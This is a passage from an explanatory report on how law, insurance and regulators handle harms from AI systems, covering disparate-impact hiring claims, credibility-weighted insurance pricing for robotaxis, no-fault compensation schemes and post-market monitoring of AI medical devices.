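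A disparate-impact claim has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. This last step resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design in product liability. It may be easier with software, because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but select different proportions of each group.

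Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb for the first step. Regulators look for a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). San José State University's handout *"4/5 Rule" Example* uses a hypothetical employer that selects 40 of 100 men (40%) and 30 of 50 women (60%). Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so the men's rate is low enough to count as evidence of adverse impact.

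If the employer had selected men at the women's rate, it would have chosen 60 of them instead of 40. So 20 of the 60 rejected men would have been selected, but nobody can say which 20. Each rejected man has a one-in-three chance of being among them. The probability-of-causation formula gives the same answer, since men's relative risk of rejection is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Under the ordinary rule all 60 would lose, like the cancer patients. Disparate impact law lets a court rule the selection method unlawful first and decide each person's remedy later. Courts sometimes divide the remedy among the claimants. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), a discrimination case in which eight firefighters had been passed over for two promotions, a federal appeals court held that the eight should share the value of two promotions.

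The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. An employer that selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 5 women fails with a ratio of 67%, but selecting one more man would raise the ratio to 83%, above the 80% threshold. A model that selects 50% of 50,000 women and 42% of 50,000 men passes with a ratio of 84%, although it selects 4,000 fewer men and chance cannot explain the gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds for both problems and proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group.

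### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained how these rules might apply to hiring software in *Title VII and AI* (2023). It has since taken the document down. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

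That September, the EEOC told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of the month. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists it needs for such cases. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed on 4 June, rules out starting or continuing any disparate-impact lawsuit. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

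Five days after the EEOC signed its plan, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to avoid it. This is a real danger, as New Haven showed when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. The Office's opinion would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination is likely, and presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. On that reading, a model that screened out one group by accident would usually be lawful, however large the gap, unless a plaintiff found an equally good alternative that the employer had refused.

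The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that workers can still sue them for disparate impact. But workers may have less to support such a suit. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has asked the White House to review its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency also moved to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforces each year. Those reports cover employees, so they could not show how many applicants a model rejected, but they could suggest where to look.

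### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main private lawsuit testing disparate impact in AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed a collective action for age discrimination, which applicants must opt in to join. The age claim rests on a different statute from Title VII. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

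More than 15,000 people have joined the age action. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up, and to refuse separate nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and offered no opinion on causation.

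Those are serious gaps in a case about group rates. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made a difference. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including the successful ones, and show whether older people did worse where the features were on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

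### Bundling the cases

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many and must show that the group's claims share a question that one trial can answer. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who said the company had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to local managers, and the majority saw nothing connecting the millions of separate choices. The women's expert on corporate culture could not say whether stereotypes had influenced 0.5% of the decisions or 95%. The Court also refused to let a judge try a sample of the claims and multiply the average award across the class, a method it called "Trial by Formula".

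Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the Court accepted an average. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson had not recorded that time. An expert used 744 video observations to calculate averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The Court let the jury apply those averages to more than 3,000 workers because each could have used the same study in an individual suit. It also did not want Tyson to benefit from its failure to keep records.

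A single model that scored every applicant in the same way would supply the common practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. Workday tries to show that no such practice existed by describing its customers' settings and recruiters. *Tyson* would help the plaintiffs most if they could show that Workday should have kept records of whom its software scored but didn't.

A class action by the 60 cancer patients could settle whether the model had a defect on one brand of scanner, and spread the cost of experts among them. It would not help a claim based on the 42% chance, because under *Tyson* a class can rely on an average only if each member could have relied on it in an individual suit. A patient suing alone with a 42% chance would lose, except in a state that allows damages for the chance itself.

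## Insurance and no-fault compensation

The difficulty of identifying the 25 newly harmed patients hardly matters to an insurer, which needs only a rough estimate of how many claims a group of customers will face and what those claims will cost.

### From claims to a price

An insurer's expected cost is the exposure multiplied by the claim rate and the average payment per claim. If a fleet drives 50 million miles and has 4.06 claims per million miles, at an average of $20,000 each, the insurer should expect 203 claims costing $4.06 million, or about 8 cents a mile. The premium also has to cover expenses and profit. A simplified formula in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* adds fixed expenses to the expected cost and divides the total by the share of the premium left after variable expenses and profit. If fixed expenses are $200,000 and variable expenses and profit take up 20%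 of the premium, the premium is about $5.3 million.

The 4.06 is the human crash rate that IIHS researchers compared with Waymo's 1.28, and the $20,000 is invented. Crash counts substitute for claim counts here, although in practice some crashes lead to no claim and others to several.

### How much a firm's own record counts

If the fleet's own rate is 1.28, the insurer has to decide whether to charge for 1.28, for 4.06 or for something in between. Actuaries settle this with credibility, the weight they give to a customer's own record. They call the weight Z and calculate:

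estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

In a textbook on insurance pricing, Werner and Modlin explain the classical way to choose Z. It uses the same square-root rule as the interval for Waymo's crash rate. An actuary might give a record full weight once there is a 90% chance that the count is within 5% of its expected value. This requires (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082 claims, where 1.645 comes from the normal distribution. With a smaller number of claims, n, Z = √(n/1,082).

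For 64 crashes, Z is about 0.24. The insurer would rate the fleet at 0.24 × 1.28 + 0.76 × 4.06, or about 3.4 crashes per million miles. The fleet's expected cost would be $3.4 million, compared with $1.28 million based on its own record alone.

Although the fleet clearly crashes less often than people do, its 64 crashes leave its true rate uncertain by about 20% in either direction, and an insurer that guesses 20% too low can lose money. A safer fleet also has to drive farther before its record gets full weight, which takes 1,082 crashes. A fleet would reach that number after 267 million miles at 4.06 crashes per million miles, but would need 845 million miles at 1.28.

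Even so, a rate 20% above 1.28 is only about 1.5, far below 3.4. The problem is using human drivers as the class. Werner and Modlin warn that the class rate can matter more than the customer's own data, and quote a professional standard against using a comparison group that actuaries cannot make reasonably similar. They suggest that new firms use competitors' rates, but most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage.

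Another method, Bühlmann credibility, accounts for how much members of the class differ. Its weight is N/(N + K), where N is the amount of experience and K is the random variation in one member's results divided by the variation between members' true rates. If true rates in the class had a standard deviation of 0.5 around 4.06, K would be about 16 million miles. Fifty million miles would then have a weight of 0.75, and the estimate would be about 2.0. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would be about 1.3. Both standard deviations are guesses, because nobody has data on enough robotaxi companies to measure how much they differ.

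Other complications raise the number of claims needed. The 1,082 figure assumes that all claims cost the same. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows how to adjust for claims of different sizes. If the standard deviation of claim size is three times the average, the requirement rises tenfold to 10,820 claims, and 64 claims get a weight of only 0.08. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent and that the risk doesn't change. Because software updates can change a fleet's risk partway through a policy, Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* recommends that insurers require operators to disclose release notes.

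### The Swiss Re study

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, began working with Waymo on this problem in 2022. Waymo (2022) explained that ordinary methods based on past claims would not work because there had been so few collisions. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with a human baseline that Swiss Re built from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. They adjusted the baseline for the areas where Waymo drives.

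Waymo had nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so human drivers would have had, and two bodily-injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26 or so. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. This second comparison helps address Koopman and Widen's worry that newer equipment might account for a self-driving fleet's advantage.

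Liability claims come closer to an error rate than crash counts do, because they mostly leave out crashes that other people caused. They also avoid the guesswork about police reports. However, both injury claims were still open, so their final cost was unknown. Every author worked for Waymo or Swiss Re, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The main result holds despite the small counts, because even allowing for chance, nine and two claims imply reductions of at least 78% and 72%.

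An insurer using the classical rule, though, would give nine claims a weight of only 0.09, so it would cut the property-damage price by about 8% for a record that was 88% better.

American insurers still say they lack the data to price automated miles differently from human ones. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write 53% of the country's car insurance, made this argument in July 2026. According to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026), NAMIC first wants credible data on the frequency, size and causes of claims and on repair costs. NAMIC told the Senate in its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) that "legitimate questions remain" about whether the industry's figures are complete and reliable. It supports a bill that would require companies to report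 their mileage. APCIA (2026), another insurers' association, also wants insurers to be able to identify which driving software a car carries.

Waymo's cars clearly produce fewer claims, but an insurer also has to know the average cost of a claim. If claims fell by 80% and the average claim became five times as expensive, the expected cost would not change. Actuarial Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* cites a nine-figure verdict against Tesla over a 2019 Autopilot crash, most of it punitive, as a sign that claims could become more expensive as they move from drivers to manufacturers. It also reports that the insurer Lemonade already gives Tesla owners rewards for miles driven with the company's Full Self-Driving software because of "far fewer accidents". A human still supervises the car during those miles, so they are of little use for pricing a car without a supervisor.

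### Insurers back away from AI

Outside driving, insurers often have no useful claims history for AI. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because nobody had excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the hacking losses that insurers once covered without pricing them. His example is a badly calibrated inspection system that approves a whole production run, turning what would have been one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time, so errors with a single cause are much harder to cover than the same number of unrelated errors.

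In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. It removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from the technology. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one for advertising-type injuries and one for a company's products and finished work. As Lyons explains, the exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any trained model able to create "content or responses", so an insurer might argue that a scan reader's report falls within it.

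*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it. A lawyer told Jergler that this number would become clear only as policies came up for renewal. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have instead begun to include AI explicitly.

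Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes a Canadian firm that sells only AI liability insurance, covering algorithmic errors, invented answers and model drift, in which a model gradually performs worse as the world departs from its training data. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports limits of $25 million or more per organisation, alongside $10 million of cyber cover. At $200,000 for each missed cancer, 125 claims would use up $25 million. One bad update at a hospital chain could cause that many claims, and any further patients would depend on whatever money the insured company had left.

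Some policies insure an AI system's error rate. Reuters' *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings* (2025) describes how the reinsurer Munich Re began to guarantee the performance of commercial AI models, and Armilla later offered similar guarantees. Under such a policy, a developer might promise a hospital that its scan reader will miss no more than 6% of cancers, and the insurer would pay the hospital if the system missed 9%. Patients would get none of that payment unless the hospital owed them compensation.

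### Paying at a line or paying for every harm

A developer has very different reasons to improve its system under a legal limit on the error rate than under strict liability, which requires it to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Suppose the developer of an AI system that reads scans owes nothing if the system misses 80 or fewer of 1,000 cancers, but owes $200,000 for every miss, including the first 80, if it misses more. Under strict liability, the developer owes $200,000 for every miss, however many there are. Retraining the model once costs $1 million, and retraining it a second time costs another $2 million.

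| Model | Missed cancers | Spent on retraining | Maker's total cost with the threshold | Maker's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse version | 81 | $0 | $16.2 million | $16.2 million |
| Current version | 80 | $0 | $0 | $16 million |
| Retrained once | 60 | $1 million | $1 million | $13 million |
| Retrained twice | 55 | $3 million | $3 million | $14 million |

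The first retraining is worthwhile because it costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm. A maker that cares only about its own costs would not do it under the threshold, but would under strict liability. Under strict liability, it would also skip the second retraining, which costs $2 million and prevents only $1 million of harm. The threshold also means that the 81st miss costs the maker $16.2 million, which gives it a strong incentive to dispute that case or turn away a few difficult scans.

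In practice, the maker's incentive to reduce errors does not stop abruptly at the threshold. A model that misses 80 cancers a year on average will miss 90 in some years by chance, so a cautious maker would aim well below a threshold of 80. A regulator could also lower the threshold to 60, and the maker would then retrain the model. But the regulator would have to know that the improvement was available at that price, and lower the threshold again whenever a cheaper improvement became available. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the maker, who has the information.

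The liability rule also affects how much a company uses its system. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people who owe nothing as long as they take care have no reason to consider the remaining risk when deciding how much of an activity to do. If a robotaxi company owes nothing while its error rate stays below a threshold, it can send empty cars around all day without paying for the crashes they add. Under strict liability, the company would pay for those crashes, so it has a reason to weigh their expected cost before adding miles.

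Insurance weakens these incentives unless the premium depends on the firm's claims record. If an insurer gives a fleet's own record a credibility weight of 0.24, reducing the fleet's expected claims by $1 million would lower its premium by only about $240,000. Large companies often keep more of the incentive by paying the first part of every loss themselves.

The main objection to strict liability is that it could slow the adoption of a machine that saves lives. The human readers miss 100 cancers, but their hospital pays only when a patient proves negligence. If 20 patients succeed, it pays $4 million. The machine misses 60, but under strict liability the hospital would pay for all of them, a total of $12 million, so a hospital that considered only liability would keep the human readers.

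This problem shrinks as machines improve. In this example, strict liability stops favouring the human readers once the machine misses fewer than 20 cancers. A driverless fleet with 1.28 crashes per million miles may already have passed the equivalent point. If human drivers paid for only half of their 4.06 crashes per million miles, they would still pay for about two, more than a fleet that paid for all of its own. Savings on staff may also outweigh the extra damages. But the objection holds for a machine that is only modestly better than people. Charging the maker only for the 25 newly harmed patients would cost $5 million, nearly the same as the human bill, but someone would have to identify those patients or use proportional liability instead. The cleaner remedy is to charge for human errors on the same terms, as some no-fault schemes do.

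### Vaccines in the United States

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market and threatened the vaccine supply. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause, but they injure a few people who might otherwise have stayed well, so the policy problem resembles that of the 25 patients.

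Vaccine buyers fund the programme through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. The injured person files a claim against the government in a special court. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If the injury and its timing match the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect in either case.

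The US vaccine injury compensation programme pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer too, even if a reasonable claim fails. In return, people must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. People who reject an award can still sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court barred claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

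The programme has paid out more than $5 billion and kept manufacturers in the market, but it has been less quick and simple than Congress wanted. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims took more than a year and many took several years, largely because so many involved injuries not listed in the table. The $250,000 cap stayed the same for decades while prices roughly tripled. The flat tax also gives manufacturers no incentive to make safer vaccines.

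Such a bargain can turn out badly for the injured, as it has under a separate programme for emergency treatments that covers COVID-19 vaccines. The programme gives companies broad protection from lawsuits, but it gives people only a year to claim and doesn't pay their lawyers. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 COVID-related claims and paid fewer than 100.

### Accidents in New Zealand

New Zealand has applied no-fault compensation to nearly every accident since 1974. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, pays for treatment and 80% of lost earnings after the first week, up to a limit. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies, and taxpayers cover people who don't earn. An injured person needs to show only that an accident caused the injury. In exchange, New Zealanders gave up the right to sue for compensation over injuries the scheme covers, though they can still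 seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct.

For a medical injury, the patient must also show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment. A missed diagnosis can qualify, but New Zealand's Court of Appeal held in 2017 that a failure to treat means not doing something that should have been done. Any of the 35 patients whose tumour no reader could see might therefore get nothing. A no-fault scheme still needs a benchmark when the complaint is that somebody failed to notice something.

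The scheme is cheap to run. In *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* (2006), Bismark and Paterson put its administrative costs at about 10% of spending, compared with 50% to 60% in malpractice systems elsewhere. But many eligible patients never claim, and the scheme treats accidents much more generously than illness. Someone who can't work after a fall gets 80% of their pay, while someone with the same disability after a stroke has to rely on ordinary welfare benefits.

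The incentives the scheme creates depend on how it sets its levies. Employers in dangerous industries pay more, and from 2015 to 2019 the levy on a car also depended on how well that model protected people in crashes. The government then dropped the car ratings, so a safer model no longer earned a discount.

### Cars in Germany

German law makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation. The keeper must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. A pedestrian has to prove that the vehicle's operation caused the injury, but not that anyone drove badly. The keeper can avoid liability by proving that an extraordinary outside event, such as a landslide, caused the accident. If two cars collide, the law divides the loss mainly by how much each contributed, so how each car was driven matters again.

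The Santa Monica crash would have been much simpler to resolve under these rules, because a court would not have had to decide whether 17 mph was too fast outside a school or whether an attentive human driver could have stopped. German law also does not hold children under ten responsible for accidental collisions with cars, so the nine-year-old's own carelessness would not ordinarily have reduced her compensation.

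Victims give up very little, because they can still sue for negligence or sue the manufacturer over a defect. Strict liability for death and injury is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the accident, but a victim who proves negligence can recover more. If the insurer pays first, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it must then prove the defect.

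German insurers also set premiums by car model. Their trade association, the GDV, reviews about 33,000 models each year and places them in classes according to recent claims. Insurers don't have to use the classes, but a model with expensive claims generally costs more to insure. This works much like the premium that Geistfeld wanted carmakers to disclose, except that it is based on claims from the road instead of tests before sale. The owner pays the higher premium, so it affects the carmaker only if buyers choose other cars. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet and writes its own software would pay it directly.

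### A levy on every scan

A similar scheme could cover the scan reader. Suppose hospitals read 200,000 scans, including those of 1,000 patients with cancer, and a fund pays $200,000 to every patient whose cancer is missed, whether by the machine or by a human reader. The machine misses 60 patients, so the fund pays $12 million, or $60 a scan. Human readers miss 100, so it pays $20 million, or $100 a scan. If the fund charges a levy at those rates, the machine has a $40 advantage on each scan, and strict payment no longer discourages hospitals from using it. If the developer prevents another ten misses, the machine's levy falls to $50.

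Credibility weighting would delay some of that reward. After 60 misses, the classical rule would have the fund give the machine's own rate a weight of about 0.24, so it would start by charging about $91 a scan. After 600 misses at the same rate, it would charge about $70. The fund could offer a larger discount sooner, but it would run short if the early results were lucky. It would also need reserves or reinsurance against a faulty update that caused several years' worth of misses at once.

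Paying all 60 patients avoids having to identify the 25, though some of the payments are then effectively health insurance. A fund could reduce those payments by having disputed scans reread blind, but it would again have to decide what a competent reader should have seen. The fund could also pay patients promptly and still recover the money from a developer that had hidden a known flaw. This would penalize bad conduct without making patients wait for the claim against the developer to be resolved.

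## Watching medical devices and AI models after release

A levy based on past misses reacts slowly, because a claim may arrive a year or more after the scan. Medical-device regulators try to find a failing product sooner through post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing data on a product's failures after it goes on sale. One injured patient is enough to trigger some of the duties they impose, while others apply only when the failure rate rises.

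### From the hospital to the recall

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading device misses a large tumour and the delay in treatment seriously harms the patient. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital has 10 working days to tell the manufacturer. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. If a doctor notices the mistake before it causes harm, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone.

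The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. When the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, where FDA staff and outside researchers look for signals, such as a cluster of similar failures. If the manufacturer finds a fault, it may repair the device, correct the instructions or take the product off the market. The FDA calls each of these actions a recall. For software, a recall may just be an update, as it was for Waymo's taxis.

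One report can start this process but rarely shows whether the device was at fault. KFF Health News counted more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which the HeartMate 3, a pump for failing hearts, may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. The manufacturer said that in nearly 90% of these cases it found no problem with the pump or how it was used. People who need such a pump are very ill, and many would have died even if it had worked perfectly. Whether 4,500 deaths is a lot depends on how many people have the pump and how long they would have lived without it.

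The FDA can order a study to find out how often a device harms patients. Section 522 of the federal device law lets it make a manufacturer follow a group of patients, usually for up to three years, if the device's failure would be likely to have serious health consequences. Researchers then know how many people used the device as well as how many were harmed. But the agency has to order each study separately, so most devices never have one.

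### What Europe asks for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires every manufacturer to have a plan for monitoring its device, even if nothing has gone wrong. Makers of riskier devices must also write regular safety reports, at least once a year for the two highest classes and every two years for the class below. Each report must weigh the device's benefits against its risks and give its sales volume, an estimate of the population using it and, where practicable, how often they use it. A regulator can use those figures to estimate exposure, which American incident reports leave out.

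Manufacturers must still report individual serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly become much sicker, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health.

Article 88 adds a duty that depends on trends rather than single events. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, or of expected side-effects, if the increase could worsen the balance between benefit and risk. They compare the observed frequency with the one they predicted in their technical documents. They also choose the statistical method and the observation period, and set out both in the surveillance plan. A manufacturer that predicts a high frequency of incidents will therefore seldom have an increase to report, unless the plan's reviewers object.

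The regulation even exempts some serious incidents from individual reporting. If a manufacturer has documented and quantified an expected side-effect, it only has to monitor the trend. A sister regulation on laboratory tests treats "expected erroneous results" the same way. If a test has a documented rate of missing 2% of infections, its maker doesn't have to report each miss, but must report a rise in the rate. It is less clear how this applies to software that reads scans, because the device regulation mentions only side-effects, and a missed tumour is not obviously a side-effect.

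### A running score

A manufacturer that tracks failures over time has to decide when a few extra are more than bad luck. One common method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

Suppose a scan reader has an accepted miss rate of 2%, and its developer wants an alarm if the rate reaches 4%. The score starts at zero and changes with every cancer patient whose result the developer can check. A miss is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so each miss adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A correct reading is slightly less likely at 4%, so each one subtracts 0.021, because the natural logarithm of 0.96/0.98 is -0.021. The score never goes below zero, so years of correct readings can't hide a new fault. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

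If the reader's error rate rises to 4%, the score rises by an average of about 0.008 per case. At that pace it would take roughly 500 cases to climb from 0 to 4, but the average wait is a little shorter, around 400, because the score can't fall below zero during early runs of good luck. If the error rate stays at 2%, the score drifts downwards and spends most of its time near zero, though a run of bad luck will occasionally carry it to 4.

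| Alarm threshold | Average cases before the chart catches a slip to 4% | Average cases before a false alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 530 | 28,000 |

Raising the threshold by one point delays the alarm by about 120 cases but makes false alarms roughly a third as frequent. The right threshold depends on how much a late alarm harms patients and how much work a false one creates for investigators. If 100 hospitals each see 1,000 cancers a year and keep their own charts with a threshold of 4, they will have about ten false alarms a year in total, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

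The developer could instead put all 100 hospitals on one chart. A fault in every copy would then set off the alarm by the time the outcomes of two days' worth of cancers were known. But if the miss rate doubled at only one hospital, the combined rate would rise only from 2% to 2.02%. To catch both kinds of fault, the developer needs the combined chart as well as one for each hospital.

### The hip that the registries caught

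A CUSUM chart uses data on both successes and failures, but incident reports contain only failures. Several countries keep registries of artificial joints that record nearly every operation and every later replacement. Data from these registries revealed problems with the ASR, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy.

An artificial hip can fail for many reasons, including a badly angled cup or an infection. When its ASR hip failed, DePuy cited surgical technique, which was hard to rule out in any one case. Australia's registry reported in 2007 that surgeons were having to replace the ASR unusually often, and DePuy withdrew it there in 2009. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% to 13% of patients had needed a replacement within five years, compared with around 3% for conventional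 hips. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASRs.

A single surgeon could easily have missed the difference. A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASRs would expect two or three to fail within five years, but about one surgeon in eight would see two or more failures among 20 conventional hips by chance. The difference is easy to detect in a registry with thousands of patients, although the worldwide recall still came three years after the Australian warning.

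The registry figures also helped individual patients. A failure rate four times the usual one gives a 75% probability of causation, which easily satisfies the doubling rule. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims. The United States had no comparable registry at the time of the recall. In 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to conduct studies under section 522.

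### AI devices in the American database

No comparable registry follows AI devices across American hospitals, so researchers have mostly had to rely on MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product types account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app. The study attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its breakdown by product type attributes about 82% to the top four types.

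The reports are concentrated in a few products, but this doesn't show that those products are the worst. Their makers may sell more of them or report problems more conscientiously. But two reports about a remote heart monitor described emergency alerts that never reached the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again.

Many of the reports are also incomplete or misleading. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date. Babic and colleagues found only two reports labelled as deaths. Both concerned users of the glucose meter, and the family's account did not link the death to the device in either case. Another report classed a missed heart condition as an injury, although the company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

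Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of those reports, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming.

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. In its first three years or so, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the company added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports don't give the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the rate per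 operation may hardly have changed.

Even finding all the relevant reports is hard. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes having to screen records by hand because the naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no estimate of AI-related harm that divides the injuries by the amount of use. In one set of 266 reports it cites, 16% described actual harm, but because this is a share of reports, it is of very little use for estimating the risk to a patient.

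### Why wrong predictions seldom become reports

Better forms would fix only some of this. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a certain disease, when the patient is in fact healthy. The device may be working properly, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. The reporting system collects one patient's file at a time, and nobody could discover this error from a single file.

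The same goes for model drift, which can happen when a hospital's patients grow older or it buys a new scanner, without anything breaking on a particular day. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it, and they have no duty to report that.

If an AI calls a scan clear and no person reads it, a missed tumour may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses letting AI clear X-rays in Britain without a radiologist. It predicts that incident reports will be insufficient and suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the scans that the AI has called normal.

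This works well for common errors but is expensive for rare ones. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 200,000 scans show cancer. A machine with a 2% miss rate would miss 20 of those cancers and leave them among about 199,000 scans marked clear. If radiologists reread one in twenty of those scans at $20 each, they would spend about $200,000 and find roughly one missed cancer. Hospitals could find more by matching old scans to later diagnoses. Breast-screening programmes already do something similar when they count interval cancers, which appear after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The count takes a year or more, but it includes patients whom the screening had failed without anyone knowing.

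### Recalls of AI devices

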